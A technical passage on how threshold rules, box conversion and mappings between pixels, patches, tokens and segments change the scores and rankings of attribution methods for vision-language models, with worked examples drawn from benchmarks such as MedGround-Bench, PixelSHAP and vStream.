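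*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that choosing thresholds with the test set's bounding boxes overestimates performance, while automatic rules underestimate it because they ignore context within the image. Automatic rules remain popular because they need no annotations. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* applies one such rule, Otsu's method, to the map of each word that names an object. Otsu's method always splits a map into two groups, even when no part of the map should score high. For function words such as "the", whose maps should be nearly empty, the paper therefore uses the average threshold of the nouns for the same image.

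*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* also uses Otsu's method, but leaves out maps in which fewer than 5% of the pixels exceed the threshold. This rule is meant to remove uninformative maps, though it would also remove a precise map of a very small target. The study repeats its comparison at fixed thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 to check whether the methods' ranking changes.

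The type of threshold rule can matter even after tuning. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, drew boxes from the maps of several methods on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared thresholds set by a fixed value, a share of the mass, and a multiple of the map's average score, tuning the number for each method and rule on held-out images. The table gives the percentage of images on which the box had an IoU below 50%.

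| Method | Fixed value | Share of mass | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (their method) | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Excitation Backprop | 46.1% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Guided Backprop | 50.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

The learned mask, found by searching for a small region where blurring removes the object from the classifier's output, ranks first, second or fourth depending on the rule. The best share of mass ranged from 10% for the gradient to 95% for the learned mask, so any single share would have suited some methods far better than others.

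### The best threshold for every image in DEX-AR

Bousselham and colleagues evaluate DEX-AR with the rule that makes the most use of the annotation. They ask a model to classify each photograph in PASCAL VOC and compare the resulting map with the masks of all the objects in it. For every map they try a set *T* of 20 equally spaced thresholds and keep the highest IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{best}} = \max_{\tau \in T} \frac{|S_\tau \cap G|}{|S_\tau \cup G|}$$

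Here $S_\tau$ is the set of units that score above the threshold $\tau$, and $G$ is the annotated region. The rule gives every method the same help, so it doesn't openly favour any. But it measures how well a map could perform if the best threshold were already known, and it hides the problem of a method whose best threshold changes from image to image.

The rule also gives poor maps a minimum score. The lowest threshold can select nearly the whole image, which yields an IoU close to the annotated region's share of the image. This minimum may partly explain why raw attention, Attention Rollout and a third baseline all scored between 19% and 21% on LLaVA-1.5.

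Alongside the best IoU, Bousselham and colleagues report relevance mass and soft IoU, neither of which needs a threshold. Soft IoU counts each unit in proportion to its score instead of treating it as in or out. On LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR led on all three scores, with a best IoU of 36.3% against 28.9% for Grad-CAM in second place. On BakLLaVA, a similar model, it led by 11 points on best IoU but by only 0.01 points on relevance mass. On PaliGemma, it was barely ahead on best IoU, with 23.6% against 23.3%, and third on relevance mass, with 20.4% against Grad-CAM's 27.0%.

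DEX-AR clearly led on soft IoU for every model. However, soft IoU depends on how high the attribution values are across the region, so a map with low values scores poorly even if it ranks the units well. Raw attention on LLaVA-1.5 had a soft IoU of only 2.0%.

Average precision needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the size of the attribution scores. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) uses it with the pointing game to compare 26 multimodal models. The highest average precision was 31.2%, compared with 5.8% for random scores. Because average precision measures only ranking, it doesn't show how well a method could outline a region.

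### MedGround-Bench and its causal filter

Xiong and colleagues need regions because their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, compares attribution maps with boxes that experts drew on chest X-rays. They took findings from three datasets and turned each into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" This gave 1,405 questions from ImaGenome, 2,108 from VinDR-CXR and 2,657 from PadChest-GR. They put the questions to six models, once asking for a direct yes or no and once for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

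Three steps then decide whether a question stays in the benchmark for a given model:

1. The model must answer the question correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image-editing model for X-rays, repaints the area inside the annotated boxes to remove the finding. The model must now change its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints the area outside the boxes, once with the instruction to show no sign of the finding and once to show no abnormality. The model must keep its original answer both times.

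Few questions survive. The table pools the three datasets and gives percentages of all 6,170 questions.

| Model | Correct, direct answer | Retained, direct answer | Retained, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.8% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.3% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.0% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
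| MedGemma1.5-4B | 61.3% | 7.7% | 9.0% |

For direct answers, 1,880 model-question pairs remain, and for reasoning, 2,060. The two medically trained MedGemma models supply 55% of the direct-answer pairs. The published averages weight every pair equally, so they depend more on these two models than on the other four.

The filter makes the annotated region a much better target than an ordinary box, but Xiong and colleagues list several limits. They cover only chest X-rays, because no other type of medical image has both expert boxes and a public editing model that can change a chosen region. The questions are all yes-or-no, and the benchmark excludes wrong answers. A region that passes the filter is necessary for the answer but may not be the only evidence. The filter may also discard questions that depend on the whole image, such as those about the heart's width relative to the chest.

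A faithful map can therefore lose precision and IoU by showing evidence outside the boxes. It can also lose recall, because RadEdit repaints all the boxes for a finding at once, so a changed answer doesn't prove that every part of the boxes mattered.

### From a map to boxes

Xiong and colleagues test 11 existing methods. Their gradient and attention methods produce maps over pixels, which they convert to boxes in the following way:

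1. Rescale the map so that its scores run from 0 to 1.
2. Select the pixels above the 90th percentile of the non-zero scores.
3. Group selected pixels that touch, including at the corners, into connected components.
4. Discard components of fewer than 16 pixels.
5. Draw the smallest upright box around each remaining component.
6. Rank the boxes by the average score of their components and keep at most ten.
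7. Enlarge the boxes to the original size of the X-ray and compare their combined area with the experts' boxes.

After the fourth step, the selection contains at most about a tenth of the non-zero pixels, unless many pixels tie at the threshold. The fifth step can enlarge it greatly, because a box includes everything between the outermost pixels of a component. For example, if the selected pixels form a diagonal line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide, the smallest upright box around it contains 10,000 pixels, about a fifth of a 224 by 224 image. If the same 100 pixels formed a 10 by 10 square, the box would add none.

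Thresholding two methods' maps at the same percentile can select the same number of pixels but produce boxes with very different areas, and the method with the more scattered pixels tends to gain recall. Discarding tiny components limits the effect of isolated pixels, but not that of thin chains or sprawling patterns.

### MedFocus and the results with a fixed threshold

Xiong and colleagues also introduce their own method, MedFocus, which chooses from a short list of regions instead of cutting a continuous map. It first locates 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the film to a normal X-ray with known regions. A segmentation model, MedSAM, then refines the outlines. MedFocus blacks out the box around each region in turn, as well as four left-right pairs such as both lungs, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

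$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t} \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid x_c)\bigr)$$

Here $y_t$ is token *t* of the original answer, *x* is the original image and $x_c$ is the image with region *c* blacked out. The question and the earlier tokens of the answer stay the same. If the answer is a single token whose probability falls from 90% to 45%, $\Delta_c$ is log 2, or about 0.69. MedFocus returns the box of the region or pair with the largest $\Delta_c$. It returns the entire image if no region brings $e^{-\Delta_c}$ below 0.75, which for a single token means its probability falls by more than a quarter.

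The table gives the direct-answer results for ImaGenome, and the IoU for VinDR-CXR in the last column.

| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall | IoU on VinDR-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 16% | 48% | 19% | 7% |
| Attention Rollout | 3% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Relevance propagation (LRP) | 6% | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 39% | 99.9% | 8% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 45% | 81% | 9% |
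| Grad-CAM++ | 31% | 44% | 65% | 7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 12% | 46% | 13% | 9% |
| Asking for boxes | 8% | 15% | 18% | 2% |
| Asking for region names, then MedSAM | 38% | 47% | 75% | 8% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 60% | 37% | 14% |
| RISE | 19% | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 65% | 80% | 15% |

Gradient-weighted attention would rank far ahead on recall. MedFocus covers less of the annotated region, but its IoU is 15 points higher because it selects much less of the film outside that region.

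Gradient-weighted attention has almost identical precision and IoU. This is because when a selection $S$ contains the whole annotated region $G$, their union is $S$, so both scores equal $|G|/|S|$. The same happens on VinDR-CXR and PadChest-GR. Recall is 100% on both datasets, and precision and IoU are both 7.7% on the first and both 22.7% on the second. Boxes that covered the entire film every time would produce this pattern. Nearly all the ImaGenome annotations include a lung region, and the top tenth of the pixels could hardly cover that much on their own, so either the boxes supplied most of the coverage or many pixels tied at the threshold.

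Even so, gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR. IoU penalises excess area only mildly when the annotated region is large. On VinDR-CXR, where the regions are much smaller, gradient-weighted attention drops to sixth place and occlusion ranks first.

MedFocus also benefits from large regions. Its list of anatomical regions comes from ImaGenome, so its candidates resemble the annotated boxes on that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, it leads occlusion by only about one point. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the list is too coarse for findings such as small nodules, for which MedFocus tends to return a whole lung.

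Some evidence for MedFocus doesn't depend on the experts' boxes. On a subset of the questions, the original answer's probability averaged 22% when the region MedFocus chose was blacked out, compared with 57% when a box of the same size elsewhere was blacked out. The filter and MedFocus both judge a region's relevance by the effect of removing it, which might give MedFocus an advantage over attention methods. But MedFocus doesn't seem to gain from using the same editor as the filter, since replacing the black boxes with RadEdit's repainting lowered its overall IoU from 37.9% to 32.3%.

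The results also vary with the model. Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the test on Lingshu-7B, another medical model, and Grad-CAM's recall on ImaGenome was 11% instead of 81%. MedFocus again had the highest IoU.

### Fixed and tuned thresholds

Thresholding at the 90th percentile could have disadvantaged some methods by selecting too small a region. In ImaGenome cases where the annotation covered both lungs, the boxes from the attention head covered at least a quarter of each lung only 5.7% of the time, compared with 57.6% for Grad-CAM and 87.8% for MedFocus.

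Xiong and colleagues therefore tuned the threshold for three of the methods. For each method and model, they tried 11 percentiles from the 50th to the 99th and chose the one with the highest average IoU on 144 held-out questions from PadChest-GR. They left the other conversion steps unchanged. They had already used these questions to choose the attention head for each model and the starting image for Integrated Gradients, so even the "fixed" results involve some tuning on annotations. The table pools all three datasets and all six models.

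| Method | Threshold | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed | 41.4% | 44.9% | 20.4% |
| Attention head | Fixed | 22.6% | 35.3% | 14.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | Fixed | 21.6% | 37.1% | 13.2% |
| Occlusion | Tuned | 67.1% | 37.6% | 25.8% |
| Attention head | Tuned | 70.2% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | Tuned | 75.5% | 34.5% | 26.4% |
| MedFocus | None | 77.7% | 45.4% | 37.9% |

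Tuning the thresholds completely reverses the methods' ranking by recall. With the fixed threshold, occlusion covers almost twice as much of the annotated region as Integrated Gradients. With tuned thresholds, Integrated Gradients leads by eight points and occlusion comes last. Both cases use the same methods, so the reversal comes from how much of each map the evaluator selects.

The order by IoU changes too, but less clearly. Occlusion goes from seven points ahead of Integrated Gradients to half a point behind, and the attention head moves from second to third. The three tuned methods are within about one point of each other, which is too close to rank them confidently. Their order by precision is the same under both thresholds, with occlusion first and the attention head last.

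MedFocus still leads by more than 11 points in IoU, so the fixed threshold doesn't explain its advantage over these three methods. The fixed threshold did make the gap look larger, since tuning raised the IoU of Integrated Gradients from 13.2% to 26.4% while lowering its precision by fewer than three points.

Pooling the results of gradient-weighted attention over the three datasets in the same way gives an IoU of 26.3%, with nearly 100% recall and no threshold tuning. The tuned maps therefore have higher precision but about the same IoU as boxes that cover nearly everything. One possible reason their IoU is not much higher is that all 144 tuning questions came from PadChest-GR, whose annotated regions are typically larger than those in VinDR-CXR. A threshold that suits larger regions will tend to select too much on films where the finding is small.

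## Converting between pixels, patches, tokens and segments

To compare a map of token scores with a region annotated in pixels, an evaluator can convert the region to tokens or the map to pixels. There are several rules for each conversion.

### Moving a region to a coarser grid

Let *M* be the set of pixels in the annotated region and $P_i$ the set of pixels in patch *i*. The coverage of the patch is the share of its pixels that lie in the region:

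$$c_i = \frac{|P_i \cap M|}{|P_i|}$$

Under the any-overlap rule, patch *i* belongs to the region if $c_i > 0$. Under the majority rule, it belongs if $c_i \geq 1/2$. Area weighting uses $c_i$ itself as the weight, so a patch can partly belong to the region.

*Focus and Follow* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, uses the any-overlap rule to count the patches on a window of 48 by 48 pixels. Patches that only share an edge with the window don't count. On PaliGemma's grid of 14-pixel patches, such a window would overlap 16, 20 or 25 patches depending on its position, although its area is less than that of 12 patches. Under the majority rule, the count would be between 9 and 16.

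*Remember-R1* (2026), a training method that rewards models for attending to annotated boxes, uses another rule, which assigns a token to a box if the centre of the token's patch lies inside the box. The table applies all four rules to a box of 20 by 20 pixels on the same 14-pixel grid. In the second column, the box's top left corner lies 4 pixels into a patch on both axes, and in the third it lies 11 pixels in.

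| Rule | Corner 4 pixels in | Corner 11 pixels in |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 4 patches | 9 patches |
| Majority | 4 patches | 1 patch |
| Centre in the box | 4 patches | 1 patch |
| Area weighting | 25% of the box in each of 4 patches | 49% in one patch, 51% spread over 8 others |

Moving the box by seven pixels more than doubles the region under one rule and cuts it to a quarter under two others. With the box in the second position, a method that selects only the middle patch has a recall of 100% under the majority rule and 11% under the any-overlap rule.

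The majority rule can also delete an object. A patch has 196 pixels, so an object of fewer than 98 pixels can never cover half of one. Thin objects can disappear whatever their length. A vertical pole 4 pixels wide covers at most 29% of each patch, so the majority rule leaves an empty region, for which recall is undefined. The any-overlap rule keeps the pole but widens it to at least 14 pixels.

When the whole image has labels, an evaluator can assign each patch to the class that covers most of it. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* to measure how widely a model's attention spreads over different kinds of object. They call it a majority-overlap rule, but the assigned class doesn't have to cover half the patch. A patch that is 40% dog, 35% sofa and 25% floor counts as dog.

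Area weighting avoids these jumps. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) uses it to turn each annotated box into a training target on a 24 by 24 grid, where each patch's weight is its share of the box's area. For evaluation, the weights give

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} c_i \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} |P_i \cap M|}{|M|}$$

where *S* is the set of selected patches. These are exactly the precision and recall that an evaluator would get by colouring in the selected patches and counting pixels, so area weighting loses nothing from the annotation. Its disadvantage is that even a perfect method can't reach 100% on both scores unless the region follows the patch boundaries.

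### Moving a map to a finer grid

The other option is to leave the region in pixels and enlarge the map. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) keeps each annotated box as a pixel mask at the image's original resolution and compares it with a region derived from attention.

The token scores first have to go back into a grid. Wall and colleagues note that this depends on the order in which the encoder reads the patches, usually row by row, and that many encoders add an extra token that doesn't represent a patch. Leaving that token in would shift every score by one position.

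Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives every pixel the score of its token, which produces a map of visible squares. Bilinear upsampling places each token's score at the centre of its patch and blends the four nearest scores for each pixel between centres. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) uses bilinear upsampling to turn attention over visual tokens into a smooth map at the original resolution.

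Bilinear upsampling adds no information about the model, though it makes the map look more precise. Suppose one token has a score of 1 and all its neighbours have 0. With nearest-neighbour upsampling, any threshold between 0 and 1 selects the token's 196 pixels. With bilinear upsampling, a threshold of 0.5 selects roughly 120 pixels and a threshold of 0.2 selects roughly 375. The choice of upsampling therefore changes the size of the selection even at a fixed threshold.

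Bilinear upsampling also affects relevance mass. In the same example, blending moves 44% of the total score out of the token's own patch and into neighbouring patches. If the annotated object fills the token's patch exactly, relevance mass is therefore 56%, compared with 100% for nearest-neighbour upsampling.

### Pooling a map into larger units

To compare pixel-level methods with token-level ones, an evaluator can pool the pixel scores into token scores. Pooling combines the scores inside each larger unit by taking their sum, mean or maximum. For patches of equal size, the sum and the mean give the same ranking. For segments, which vary in size, the rankings can differ greatly. If a background segment has 100 tokens with a score of 1 each and an object has 5 tokens with a score of 10 each, the background ranks higher by sum (100 to 50) and the object ranks higher by mean (10 to 1). The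 maximum does not depend directly on size, but a single noisy pixel can determine it.

Negative scores add another choice. Many gradient and relevance-propagation methods give negative scores to parts of the input that count against the output. The table pools three patches of four pixels each.

| Pooling rule | Patch P: 8, 0, 0, 0 | Patch Q: 3, 3, 3, 3 | Patch R: 9, −9, 1, −1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
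| Sum | 8 | 12 | 0 | Q, P, R |
| Maximum | 8 | 3 | 9 | R, P, Q |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 12 | 20 | R, Q, P |
| Sum of positive scores | 8 | 12 | 10 | Q, R, P |

Each rule gives a different ranking. The plain sum makes patch R look irrelevant because its positive and negative scores cancel out. The sum of absolute values ranks R first, which is appropriate for measuring where the model is sensitive, but not for identifying what supported the answer. Setting negative scores to zero before pooling gives R a score of 10, while doing so after pooling gives it 0.

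Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute value of their scores when they test how removing parts of the input changes an answer. Their own method never produces negative scores, so this choice can only affect the methods they compare it with. For those methods, a token that counted strongly against the answer would rank near the top, and removing it could make the answer more likely.

Resizing a map with nearest-neighbour interpolation can also act as a kind of pooling. *SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) uses it to fit scores from one vision encoder to a different model's token grid. Shrinking a 32 by 32 map to 16 by 16 this way keeps one score in four and discards the rest.

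### Which pixels a token stands for

All these conversions require the evaluator to know which pixels each token covers. PaliGemma uses one patch per token (a merge factor of 1), while Gemma 3 merges each 4 by 4 block of patches into one token (a merge factor of 16). With 14-pixel patches, each Gemma 3 token covers 56 by 56 pixels of the resized image.

*Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) adds up the language model's attention to visual tokens and maps it back onto the vision encoder's patch grid. In a model that merges patches, this finer grid adds no detail, because the language model's attention doesn't distinguish between patches merged into the same token.

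Tokens don't have to cover square regions either. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) groups patches with similar content into clusters and gives each cluster one token. To draw a map, it projects a token's attention onto every patch in the cluster. An evaluator computing relevance mass from this map has to decide whether each patch gets the token's full score or an equal share of it. A cluster of 40 patches with an attention of 0.1 has a larger total than a cluster of 5 patches with an attention of 0.3 if each patch gets the full score (4 versus 1.5), but a smaller one if the patches share it (0.1 versus 0.3).

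Preprocessing changes the position of the grid. Suppose a model reads a rectangle of the original image that starts at horizontal position $x_0$ and has width *w*, and divides it into *n* columns of tokens. Counting from zero, column *j* covers the positions from

$$x_0 + \frac{jw}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad x_0 + \frac{(j+1)w}{n}$$

and the same formula applies to the rows. If a model squeezes a photograph of 1,280 by 960 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid, each token covers 80 by 60 original pixels. If it first crops the photograph to the central square, each token covers 60 by 60, and the model never receives the outer 160 pixels on either side. No method can find an annotated object in those strips, so an evaluator should exclude it or at least report it separately.

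*Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* records each resize and crop so that patch edges can be mapped back to the original image. To produce a box, it adds up the predicted probabilities in each column and row, finds the shortest run of columns and the shortest run of rows that each hold at least 80% of the total, and maps the outer edges of those runs back to the image. The box holds at least 60% of the probability, since at most 20% can lie outside the columns and at most 20% outside the rows.

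Models with variable resolution use different grids for different images. Ten tokens cover 3.9% of the image in the 224-pixel version of PaliGemma but only 0.2% in the 896-pixel version, so a budget of ten tokens isn't equivalent across the two. Song and Yoo note that the mapping from patches to tokens depends on each model's encoder and preprocessing, and keep it fixed within each experiment.

Tiling complicates the mapping further. Some models cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately, often together with a small copy of the whole image. A pixel can then belong to two tokens of different sizes. *Focus and Follow* handles a similar case, where a baseline adds a close-up crop to the full view. It maps the crop's patches back to the original image and counts both tokens where they overlap. This is sensible for counting tokens, but a pixel map needs one score per pixel. If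 the evaluator adds the overlapping scores, the cropped area gets higher scores because more tokens cover it. Averaging them avoids this, but can dilute a strong score from the close-up.

### The limit set by a coarse grid

Suppose an object covers 25 pixels and lies entirely inside one token of 14 by 14 pixels. The best possible selection is that token alone. It contains the whole object, so recall is 100%, but

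$$\text{Precision} = \text{IoU} = \frac{25}{196} \approx 13\%$$

No method that selects whole tokens can do better, even if it finds the right token every time. With Gemma 3's 56-pixel tokens, the limit falls to 0.8%.

The object's position also matters. If the 25 pixels form a square over the corner where four tokens meet, the best selection is the token that contains the most object pixels, which is 9. Precision is then 4.6% and IoU 4.2%. Selecting all four tokens restores full recall but lowers precision and IoU to 3.2%.

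The limit is less severe for larger objects, but it can still affect whether a method passes a test. For the 20 by 20 box in the earlier table, the best possible IoU is 51% in the first position and 49% in the second. If a test required an IoU of 50%, a perfect token-level method would pass in the first position and fail in the second.

Bilinear upsampling can get past the limit because a high threshold selects an area smaller than a token. This only helps if the object lies where the interpolation puts the peak. For an isolated token, the peak is always at the centre of the patch, so the selection can completely miss an object near the edge. A gain in precision from a smoother map therefore doesn't show that the method located the object more accurately.

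An evaluator can report a method's score alongside the best score the grid allows. An IoU of 12% is nearly perfect if the limit is 13%, but poor if the limit is 90%.

### Objects as units in PixelSHAP

Scoring whole objects removes the problem of partial patches, but a separate model then decides what the units are. For PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt uses GroundingDINO to detect the objects and SAM to outline them. The value *v*(*C*) of a combination *C* of visible objects is the similarity in meaning between the model's answer to that version of the image and its original answer. For *n* objects, the score of object *i* is its Shapley value:

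$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in similarity from making object *i* visible, and the fraction weights each combination so that every order of adding the objects counts equally. Suppose an image contains a cup and a plate. The similarity is 0.2 with neither visible, 0.8 with the cup alone, 0.3 with the plate alone and 1 with both. Adding the cup raises the similarity by 0.6 if the plate is hidden and by 0.7 if it is visible, so the cup scores the average, 0.65. The plate scores 0.15 by the same method. The two scores add up to 0.8, the total increase in similarity from showing neither object to showing both.

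Ten objects already have 1,024 combinations. PixelSHAP therefore hides each object alone first and then samples further combinations at random.

The way the method hides an object also affects the result. Blacking out the exact outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognise, while blacking out the whole box can hide parts of other objects. Goldshmidt's preferred version blacks out the box but leaves other objects inside it visible. The table shows how often the top-ranked object was the intended one.

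| Model | Exact outline | Whole box | Box without other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 58% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 50% | 51% | 53% |

Always choosing the object nearest the centre was right 37% of the time, and always choosing the largest was right 23%. PixelSHAP beats both, but these simple rules achieve a large part of its success rate without examining the model. GPT-4o wrote the questions and chose the intended objects, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o's choices of relevant objects.

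Using objects as units also limits which regions can get a score. PixelSHAP can't score an object that the detector misses, and it can't score grass or sky unless the detector treats them as objects. Even if a model recognised sheep by the hillside around them, only objects would have scores in the map.

### Feature-based segments in vStream

vStream, the system in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, divides the entire image into segments, including the background. It takes features from DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and groups visual tokens with similar features. The number of segments adapts to the image and usually lies between 16 and 128. The median was 48 for ordinary photographs and 75 for charts and website screenshots.

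vStream measures a segment's effect by blocking the language model's attention to all of the segment's tokens and recording how much the log-probability of the generated text falls. This is too slow to do for every step of a long answer, so vStream trains a small linear model to predict the fall from the attention weights. Blocking attention removes the tokens cleanly, but the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so some information from the blocked segment can still reach the answer through neighbouring segments.

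vStream can also turn the segment scores back into a patch map. If segment *R* has the score $\Delta_R$, patch *i* in that segment gets

$$s_i = \Delta_R \cdot \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is DINOv3's own attention to the patch. For example, if a segment scores 12 and its four patches have attention values in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 4, they get 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 6. The patch scores always add up to the segment's score. But the differences within a segment come from DINOv3, which never sees the question and plays no part in the answer. If the finer map highlights a dog's face within a dog segment, this shows what stands out to DINOv3, and the vision-language model may have relied on the tail.

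The developers compared three ways of dividing the image: random rectangles, a regular grid of Voronoi cells (in which each token joins the nearest of a set of evenly spaced points) and the feature-based segments. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of hiding segments, and the feature-based segments did clearly better than both alternatives. They also defined a token-wise version, in which every visual token is its own unit, but the published comparison doesn't include it, so it doesn't show whether feature-based segments beat single tokens.

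A second comparison keeps the DINOv3 features and changes how vStream groups them. K-means, a standard clustering method, needs a fixed number of segments.

| Grouping | Rank correlation | Fall in log-probability after hiding the top 5 segments |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, 16 segments | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| K-means, 32 segments | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| K-means, 64 segments | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| K-means, 128 segments | 0.67 | 0.91 |
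| Adaptive number | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The 0.02 lead over 64 fixed segments is within the variation between the paper's tables, since another table gives a correlation of 0.72 for what appears to be the same adaptive setup. The last column also compares unequal amounts of the image, because five segments out of 16 cover 31% of it on average, while five out of 128 cover only 4%.

The choice of features affected the correlation more than increasing the number of segments beyond 32 did. The correlation was 0.72 with features from DINOv3, compared with 0.63 for CLIP and 0.65 for SigLIP, two models trained to match images with text. The developers acknowledge that the segments may fail to isolate small objects and fine print. DINOv3 reads a 224-pixel copy of the image in patches of 16 pixels, so the segments are also limited by a coarse grid.

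For their main comparison, the developers convert every other method's map to the same segments by adding up the scores inside each one. This gives all the methods the same units, but it favours large segments. For example, a map with equal scores everywhere would rank the largest segment first. Summing may suit a test based on hiding segments, since hiding a larger area tends to have a larger effect, but it would be much less suitable for testing whether the top segment matches a small annotated object.

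### Combining several grids in ERCR

A token grid can also break up the evidence for one object. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in logit lens maps in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*. The logit lens takes the internal vector of each visual token, applies the step the model normally uses to score possible next words, and reads off the score for the word the model wrote. It scores each token separately, although the model has already mixed information between them. If an object crosses several tokens, some may get high scores and their neighbours low ones, which leaves a patchy map.

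Their method, ERCR, reads the image on several grids and looks for evidence that recurs:

1. Generate the answer from the full-size image and fix the word to explain.
2. Make copies of the image at 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times its size.
3. Compute a logit-lens map for the same word on each copy.
4. Map the results back to the original image grid and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1.
5. Average the maps.

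With 14-pixel patches and no merging, a 448-pixel image would have grids of 32 by 32, 24 by 24 and 16 by 16 tokens. Every boundary in the coarsest grid is also in the finest, so in this example only the middle grid adds boundaries that the finest lacks. Averaging across the three grids reduces a peak that appears on only one of them to a third of its height, but preserves the strength of evidence that appears on all three.

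The second part of ERCR removes patterns that the map shares with earlier words in the prompt and answer. It compares the model's 50 most likely next words at each earlier position with those at the current one, and gives more weight to positions where the lists differ. The weighted average of the earlier words' maps is the context map $\hat{A}$. ERCR then subtracts as much of it as best fits the current map *A*:

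$$R = A - \beta\hat{A}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle A, \hat{A}\rangle}{\langle \hat{A}, \hat{A}\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two maps position by position and summing the results. ERCR sets the negative values in *R* to zero and smooths the rest. Liang and colleagues show that the subtraction also removes real evidence if the word's own region overlaps with the context map. This could easily happen in a caption that mentions a dog and then its collar.

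Using three views instead of one nearly doubles the computation, from 3.5 to 6.5 trillion operations per image in the paper's test, but running time rises by only about a fifth compared with an earlier logit-lens method. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one grid, but it can't recover details that all three grids miss, and the half-size copy blurs small objects. The extra maps also come from images that the model didn't use when it wrote the answer. If the model processes a smaller copy differently, the average partly reflects processing that didn't produce the answer.

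## How granularity changes recall and the ranking of methods

The rules for converting maps and regions can change which of two methods has the higher recall, even if both methods select the same number of pixels and neither map changes.

### Two methods and one object

Suppose a model reads an image of 12 by 12 pixels as nine patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The annotated object fills the centre patch and covers two pixels in each of the patches above, to the left and to the right, for a total of 22 pixels. Methods A and B (unrelated to the earlier maps A and B) each mark 16 pixels as relevant. The matrices give the number of annotated or marked pixels in each patch.

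$$\text{Object}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\2&16&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{A}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3&0\\3&7&3\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{B}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&16&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

All seven of method A's pixels in the centre lie on the object, and so do two of its three pixels in each neighbouring patch. Method A therefore finds 13 of the object's 22 pixels, while method B finds 16. The table compares the two methods under different units and rules.

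| Unit and rule | Recall, A | Recall, B | IoU, A | IoU, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 59% | 73% | 52% | 73% |
| Patches, any overlap | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Patches, majority rule for the object only | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Patches, majority rule for object and selection | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Top patch only, any overlap | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Method B has higher pixel recall, but method A has higher patch recall under the any-overlap rule. The ranking changes because three of the object's four patches hold only 6 of its 22 pixels, yet each counts as much as the centre patch. Method B misses those 6 pixels, which are 27% of the object's pixels but account for 75% of its patches. Method A misses nine pixels but touches all four patches, so it gets full patch recall. It could have got the same score by marking one pixel in each patch.

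Converting to patches also makes the methods' selections different sizes. Both methods marked 11% of the pixels, but method A's selection grows to four of the nine patches, or 44% of the image, while method B's stays at 11%. IoU doesn't penalise the larger selection here, as it normally would, because the any-overlap rule also enlarges the object to the same four patches that method A selects.

Under the majority rule, the three neighbours count as background because the object covers only 2 of the 16 pixels in each. They would also be background under the rule that Song and colleagues use, which assigns each patch to the class that covers most of it. Both methods touch the one remaining object patch, so they have the same recall, but the three background patches that method A selected still lower its IoU. If the evaluator also applies the majority rule to the selection, method A selects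 nothing, because it marked only 7 of the 16 pixels in the central patch. Marking 8 would raise its recall from 0% to 100%, since the rule requires only half of the patch.

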